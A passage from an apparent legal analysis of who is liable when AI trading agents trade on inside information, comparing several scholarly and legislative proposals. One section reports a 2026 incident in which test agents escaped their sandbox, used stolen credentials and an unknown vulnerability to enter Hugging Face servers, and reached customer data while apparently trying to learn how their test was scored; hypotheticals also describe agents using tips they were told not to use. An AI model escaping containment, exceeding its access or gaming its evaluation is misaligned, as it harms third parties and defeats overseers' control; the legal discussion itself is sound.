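Fletcher and Le's proposal would be a major change, because developers have usually faced legal action for what they did after something went wrong. In a 2011 case they describe, the SEC charged the AXA Rosenberg group of investment advisers with hiding an error in a quantitative model. The error had disabled a risk control and cost investors $217 million. The SEC later brought a case against Barr Rosenberg, who had designed the model, over his part in the concealment. Under the proposal, the error alone could have been enough for liability.

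One objection is that too many people contribute to an AI system for any of them to be held responsible for it. In Hilbert's example, one company supplies data, a second trains a model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it. He suggests borrowing from American law on toxic waste, under which each contributor is liable and must show why its share should be smaller. Fletcher and Le's approach avoids some of this difficulty by naming the responsible person before anything goes wrong. But it would be harsh to hold one engineer responsible for a model that hundreds of people at another company trained.

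Developers can also object that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Hilbert replies by comparing the developer to the maker of a die, who does not choose how any roll lands but does choose the number of sides and their balance, and so can be responsible for a known risk of harm. By 2026, model makers knew that agents sometimes trade on tips they are told not to use, even if none could have predicted the purchase in Case 2. This knowledge might make a developer negligent, but it would not amount to scienter for a particular trade.

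The deployer's control of the data is a more serious objection. In Case 2, neither the vendor nor the model maker could see the firm's drive, and the firm could have kept the memo off it. Hilbert accepts that a developer's share of responsibility should shrink if a customer removes its safeguards. The same reasoning suggests a smaller share when the customer supplies the inside information.

Fletcher and Le partly anticipate this objection, because they also want regulators to check the data and see the source code that processes it. They point out that the American consumer-finance regulator obtained the code of Upstart, a company whose AI assesses borrowers, along with tests of its effects. When the CFTC proposed access to the source code of trading algorithms, the industry strongly resisted, and Fletcher and Le think this may be why the proposal failed. They acknowledge that code alone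 is not enough. It would reveal even less about a language model, whose behavior depends mostly on billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like a program.

Fletcher and Le's argument works best for a firm that builds its own agent, because that firm chooses the design and the data. The FINRA rule covers outside vendors and model makers only if they are FINRA members. Fletcher and Le do not address whether private parties should be able to sue developers.

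### The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit

The closest real test of a developer's responsibility involves hacking rather than trading. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when the agents escaped from what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets while apparently looking for the answers to a test. The outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

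On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew the models could behave destructively, deliberately removed or left out protections during testing, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

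Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed 27. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

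California's claims avoid many of the obstacles to a private suit. The state alleges unfair and deceptive business practices and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that the public shares. It does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, or that the state itself was injured. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make the company surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

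Even if California wins, the result may do little to settle whether the model's maker is liable in Case 2 or Case 4. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face agents on its own computers and for its own purposes, so it was both deployer and developer. A company that rents out a model with its safeguards in place could reasonably argue that its position is different. The 80 incidents could matter more widely, because a developer with that record would struggle to call the next escape unforeseeable, whoever was running the agent.

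Suppose instead that the escaped agents had found a company's unpublished results and bought its shares through an OpenAI account. The false logins might count as deception under *Dorozhko*, but the SEC would still have to prove that someone at OpenAI acted with scienter, a problem Hall raised after the attack. The SEC's best evidence of recklessness would be the warning signs that California describes, though they suggested hacking rather than trading.

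California's own claims might not fill the gap. A state appeals court held in *Bowen v. Ziasun* (2004) that the Unfair Competition Law does not cover securities transactions, although a later decision read that ruling narrowly. A single purchase would also probably not be a public nuisance. At $2,500 per violation, the state would have to prove 144 violations against one defendant to match the $360,000 that the SEC could seek for a $120,000 profit.

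### The draft SAFE AI Act

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could cover the model maker in Case 2, even though nobody there knew about the memo. It would depend on whether buying shares on an exchange counts as an action "against" the bidder or the shareholders who sold, and whether they could recover a purely financial loss. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the bill's description much more easily.

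## Proposed rules for trades that nobody intended

Under current American law, the firm in Case 2 or Case 3 can probably keep its $120,000 if nobody there had scienter. Lawyers and scholars have proposed several rules that could change this. They disagree most about firms that did nothing wrong, so a variation of Case 2 is a useful test.

Suppose the firm keeps its deal files away from the agent, tests those barriers with planted memos, and monitors the agent's orders. The bidder's banker then uploads the memo to the wrong folder under a misleading name, before anyone has put the target on the firm's restricted list. The agent opens the file and buys the target's shares, and the firm makes $120,000 from confidential information despite having taken every reasonable precaution.

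### Earlier work on trading algorithms

Scholars met a similar problem when conventional algorithms began to disrupt markets. Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, examined the three standards that securities law uses and found that each fits automated trading poorly:

- **Intent** works when a trader programs a familiar fraud such as spoofing. It fails when an algorithm with a lawful aim disrupts other traders because that is the cheapest way to reach it, for example by sending and canceling huge numbers of orders.
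- **Negligence** requires regulators to decide how much error is reasonable in programs that have to predict the market. A lenient standard gives firms little reason to control their algorithms. Under a strict one, even a small error can still spread through connected markets within seconds.
- **Strict liability** assumes that firms can plan for the harm. A toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be defective can set money aside for claims, but a trading firm can't predict how far an error will spread. If a minor mistake could bankrupt it anyway, it may as well gamble on riskier strategies.

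Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, extended the problem to systems that learn their own strategies. Such a system might learn to manipulate markets for profit, or to collude with other algorithms, without anyone programming it to. They argue that tests of intent and causation can fail when nobody can explain how the system reached its strategy.

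The difficulty with intent also applies to insider trading, since an agent rewarded for profit might learn that opening deal documents is profitable. Yadav's objections to negligence and strict liability apply less well. Any active algorithm might end up manipulating the market, because manipulation is a way of trading, but insider trading requires secret information that the firm can try to keep from the agent. The cost is also easier to predict, because the penalty for the violation in Case 2 cannot exceed three times the profit. The firm therefore does not face the unlimited losses that worry Yadav.

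But insider trading is harder to detect than manipulation, which often leaves a pattern in market data. A single purchase of 10,000 shares looks like any other, and the evidence that explains it is in the firm's own records.

### Strict liability for the deployer

The simplest rule would hold whoever runs the agent liable whenever it trades on inside information, however careful they were. The SEC would have to prove that the agent used the information, but not what anyone knew or intended.

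Federal law already takes away some trading profits without proof of fault. Under Section 16(b) of the Exchange Act, a company can recover the profit that its directors, officers and owners of more than 10% of its shares make by buying and selling those shares within six months. *High-frequency trader was 'insider' for purposes of short-swing trading* (Powell, 2019) describes a trader who made thousands of trades in two companies' shares in one week. His holdings passed 10% that week, so a court let the companies pursue him for more than $13 million. Section 16(b) would rarely apply to a purchase as small as the one in Case 2, but Congress could write a similar rule for trading agents.

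The best argument for such a rule is that the deployer chooses what the agent can read and keeps what the agent earns. A firm that could keep the profit from unintended insider trades would benefit from not knowing what its agent reads.

Returning only the profit would not deter a careless firm, though, because the firm would lose nothing when the SEC caught it and would keep the money when the SEC didn't. With the maximum penalty of $360,000 added, the firm would pay $480,000. If the SEC caught one such trade in four, the average payment per trade would be $480,000 ÷ 4 = $120,000, which equals the profit. If it caught fewer, the firm would still make money on average by being careless.

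Bathaee opposes strict liability as a general rule for AI because people who cannot predict what a system will do cannot adjust it or buy suitable insurance. The maker of an ordinary product has data on how often it injures people, but the maker of an opaque AI system may have no such data. Strict liability could also keep new companies out of the market because, unlike large companies, they could not absorb the liability.

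These objections are weaker for insider trading, because the danger of giving an agent access to deal documents is foreseeable even if a particular purchase is not. A more serious problem is that a careful firm could pay as much as one that had left every deal file open. A judge might reduce the careful firm's penalty, but the firm would still have a securities fraud judgment against it, although nobody there had deceived anyone. After *Hochfelder* and *Aaron*, the rule would probably also need new legislation.

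### Judging people by reasonableness

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose objective standards that don't depend on state of mind. Where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human actor, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI program acted reasonably. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of fiduciaries, the higher standard would remain. Either the deployer or the developer could have to pay, depending on who had been careless.

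They argue that the law examines a person's state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a defendant understood that his online messages were threatening, partly so that people would not censor their lawful speech out of fear. An AI program has no such liberty.

But people and firms would pay the penalties, and the scienter requirement protects them from being found to have committed fraud when they made an honest mistake. Ayres and Balkin's argument about the program's liberty does not answer that objection.

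Their test also conflicts with their own principle that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human with an AI agent. The careful firm could be liable for a human trader's fraud despite its precautions, but would not be for the same purchase by an AI agent.

Firms would probably argue that nobody could have foreseen how the agent would find the memo. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries, rejects a similar defense, in which a developer calls a harm unforeseeable because its exact cause was new or obscure. On that view, a court should ask whether the firm could have foreseen that its agent might trade on a stray deal document, not whether it could have foreseen the misnamed file.

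In December 2023 Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy proposed a related rule in the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. According to Ayres and Balkin, the bill would have replaced scienter with strict liability unless the person "took reasonable steps to prevent" the conduct. That exception makes the rule much closer to negligence than to strict liability. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

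### Treating the agent as an employee

The law treats employees' conduct as the company's because the company controls it and benefits from it. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, argues that both reasons apply equally to the algorithms a company runs. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes that if a company has substantial control over an algorithm and gets substantial benefits from it, the company should be liable for the harm it causes "just as if the algorithm were a human employee".

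Without such a rule, companies could reduce their liability by automating. Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) points out that the law defines corporate wrongs, including criminal insider trading, by what employees do. *AI accountability from the outside in* suggests that AI may eventually push the law toward judging the company as a whole, with little regard for whether its managers were personally at fault.

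The control test could be hard to apply if the firm in Case 2 rents its model, because the firm chooses the data and instructions but the developer trained the model. A bigger problem is that ordinary principles already attribute the purchase to the firm, but the SEC still needs to prove scienter. Diamantis's 2020 article proposes inferring a guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct by people or algorithms. That might work against a firm whose agent bought shares just before ten different takeovers, but not against a firm whose agent made only one such purchase.

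*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis 2023) also criticizes this whole family of rules. It sets out criteria for making companies liable for their algorithms, including fair outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and concludes that most available liability models fail them.

### Using the agent's design as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang propose "operational agency", a method of reading a system's design as evidence of human fault. It would leave the existing liability rules in place, and whoever was at fault under those rules would pay.

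Mukherjee and Chang compare this with older legal fictions. Under Roman law, an owner who gave a slave a fund to trade with was fully liable for transactions the owner had ordered, but liable for others only up to the value of the fund. They also draw on the innocent-agent doctrine, under which someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty of it. That doctrine resembles Case 1, in which the employee uses the trading agent, but it does not fit Case 2, because nobody there used the agent to commit fraud.

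The main advantage of operational agency is that courts could apply it without new legislation. In the original Case 2, a court would consider that the agent pursued profit, that it could predict how a bid would affect the share price, and that the only safeguard against its using the memo was an instruction. But weak safeguards are mainly evidence of carelessness, and the SEC would still have to prove scienter. Operational agency would therefore be more useful alongside a negligence rule than under the present law.

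### Liability that rises with risk and autonomy

Some proposals would apply different standards to different uses of AI. Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the NYU Journal of Law & Business, would make liability depend on:

1. the purpose of the AI system and how predictable its harms are;
2. what its designers intended and how autonomously it works;
3. how closely people supervise it and how transparent its decisions are.

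Under Choudhuri's proposal, a company going public would be strictly liable if it prepared its registration statement with autonomous AI and without meaningful safeguards. If AI only helped draft routine disclosures under close supervision, the SEC would still have to prove scienter. Choudhuri also suggests requiring a human to authorize significant transactions that AI makes for investment advisers' clients.

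Bathaee proposes a similar scale. The current tests of intent would still apply to a transparent system that humans supervise, while the user of an opaque, autonomous system would bear the risk of its mistakes. Bathaee opposes strict liability in general but would accept its equivalent for autonomous AI where a failure could harm many others, such as in a highly interconnected market.

A sliding scale would treat an agent that spends $400,000 on its own differently from a program that corrects a lawyer's grammar. But firms would struggle to know in advance which standard applied to them. Both of Choudhuri's examples concern disclosures, and a trading agent with good safeguards falls somewhere between them. Under Bathaee's scale, the careful firm could argue that it should be liable only for negligence, because buying 10,000 shares does not endanger an interconnected market. The SEC could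 answer that using an opaque agent to trade was itself negligent.

### Separating status, attribution and governance

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate questions of status, attribution and governance. Status is whether an AI system is a legal person, and they would continue to deny it personhood. Attribution is about whose conduct and intent the system's behavior should count as in law. Governance covers practical arrangements such as regulation, record-keeping and insurance. A court could therefore attribute an agent's purchase to a firm without giving the agent any rights.

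A court deciding whether to treat the agent's behavior as intentional would consider the agent's autonomy, its persistence in pursuing goals, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where it operates. Gervais and Nay name finance as an area that justifies a lower threshold. Developers, deployers and users would be liable according to their roles.

Their approach would stop each of these parties from blaming the system's autonomy. But Gervais and Nay do not say how much weight each factor should have. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) caution that the factors are not yet a recognized legal test. The reliance factor also fits insider trading poorly, because the shareholders who sold to the agent did not know it existed.

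Attribution also requires a person or firm to attribute the conduct to. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, who observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find and question. An AI agent may have no such human behind it. This is less of a problem in Case 2, where the firm is easy to identify, than it would be for an agent that nobody admits to running.

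For harms that are hard to trace to anyone's fault, Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance, shared compensation funds or making the business liable as a whole. In Yadav's version of a shared fund, as Markets Media describes it, exchanges and other trading venues would contribute. Compensation would come first from the reserve of the venue at fault, which would give the venues a reason to monitor one another. Such a fund would be more useful after a market crash than in Case 2, where the firm can pay from its $120,000 profit.

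### Hall's call for Congress to act first

In an article that Davis Polk outlines, Hall calls for prompt legislation instead of the "trial-and-error enforcement approach we tried with crypto". Hall expects responsibility to fall on whoever put the system into the market. That could be the deployer, the developer or, under Fletcher and Le's proposal, the person who designed the algorithm.

Congress could change the scienter requirement through legislation, and firms would then know the rule before being penalized for breaking it. But Congress may not act soon, and a law written before the first real case might address the wrong problem. Diamantis, discussing proposals to make algorithms legal persons, called relying on Congress for prompt action "a poor bet".

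### What the careful firm would pay

The table applies each rule to the careful firm. Most of the proposals do not specify amounts, so the entries are inferred from their reasoning. The firm would make any payment unless the developer had also been at fault.

| Rule | Would the firm return the $120,000? | Could it also pay a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Present American law | Probably not | No |
| Strict liability | Yes | Yes, up to $360,000 |
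| The 2023 Senate bill | No | No |
| Reasonableness (Ayres and Balkin) | No, unless a higher fiduciary standard applied | No, with the same exception |
| The agent as employee (Diamantis) | Yes | Probably not |
| Operational agency (Mukherjee and Chang) | Probably not | No |
| Sliding scale (Choudhuri) | Probably not | Probably not |
| Sliding scale (Bathaee) | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Attribution without status (Gervais and Nay) | Probably | Perhaps |
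| Legislation first (Hall) | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

Treating the agent as an employee would probably not expose the firm to a penalty, because Section 21A bars penalizing anyone solely for employing a violator. Congress would have to change that provision or treat the firm itself as the violator.

A compromise would be to make the careful firm return its profit, without a penalty or a finding of fraud, and to penalize only careless firms. This would resemble Section 16(b). The firm could not fairly complain about losing money it made only because its agent read someone else's secret. The rule would be one-sided, since the firm would have borne the loss if the bid had collapsed and the shares had fallen, but that seems a reasonable cost of using a trading agent. The rule would also give even a careful firm some reason to improve its barriers.

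Case 3 also raises the question of who must prove what caused the trade. Even under strict liability, the SEC would have to show that the memo in the training data influenced the purchase, which might be impossible. Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a defendant that controls a system but cannot explain its behavior. Bathaee would sometimes require the user of an opaque, autonomous system to justify its decisions. Either change could matter more here than the choice between negligence and strict liability, because it would shift the burden of proof to the firm, and neither side could easily meet that burden.
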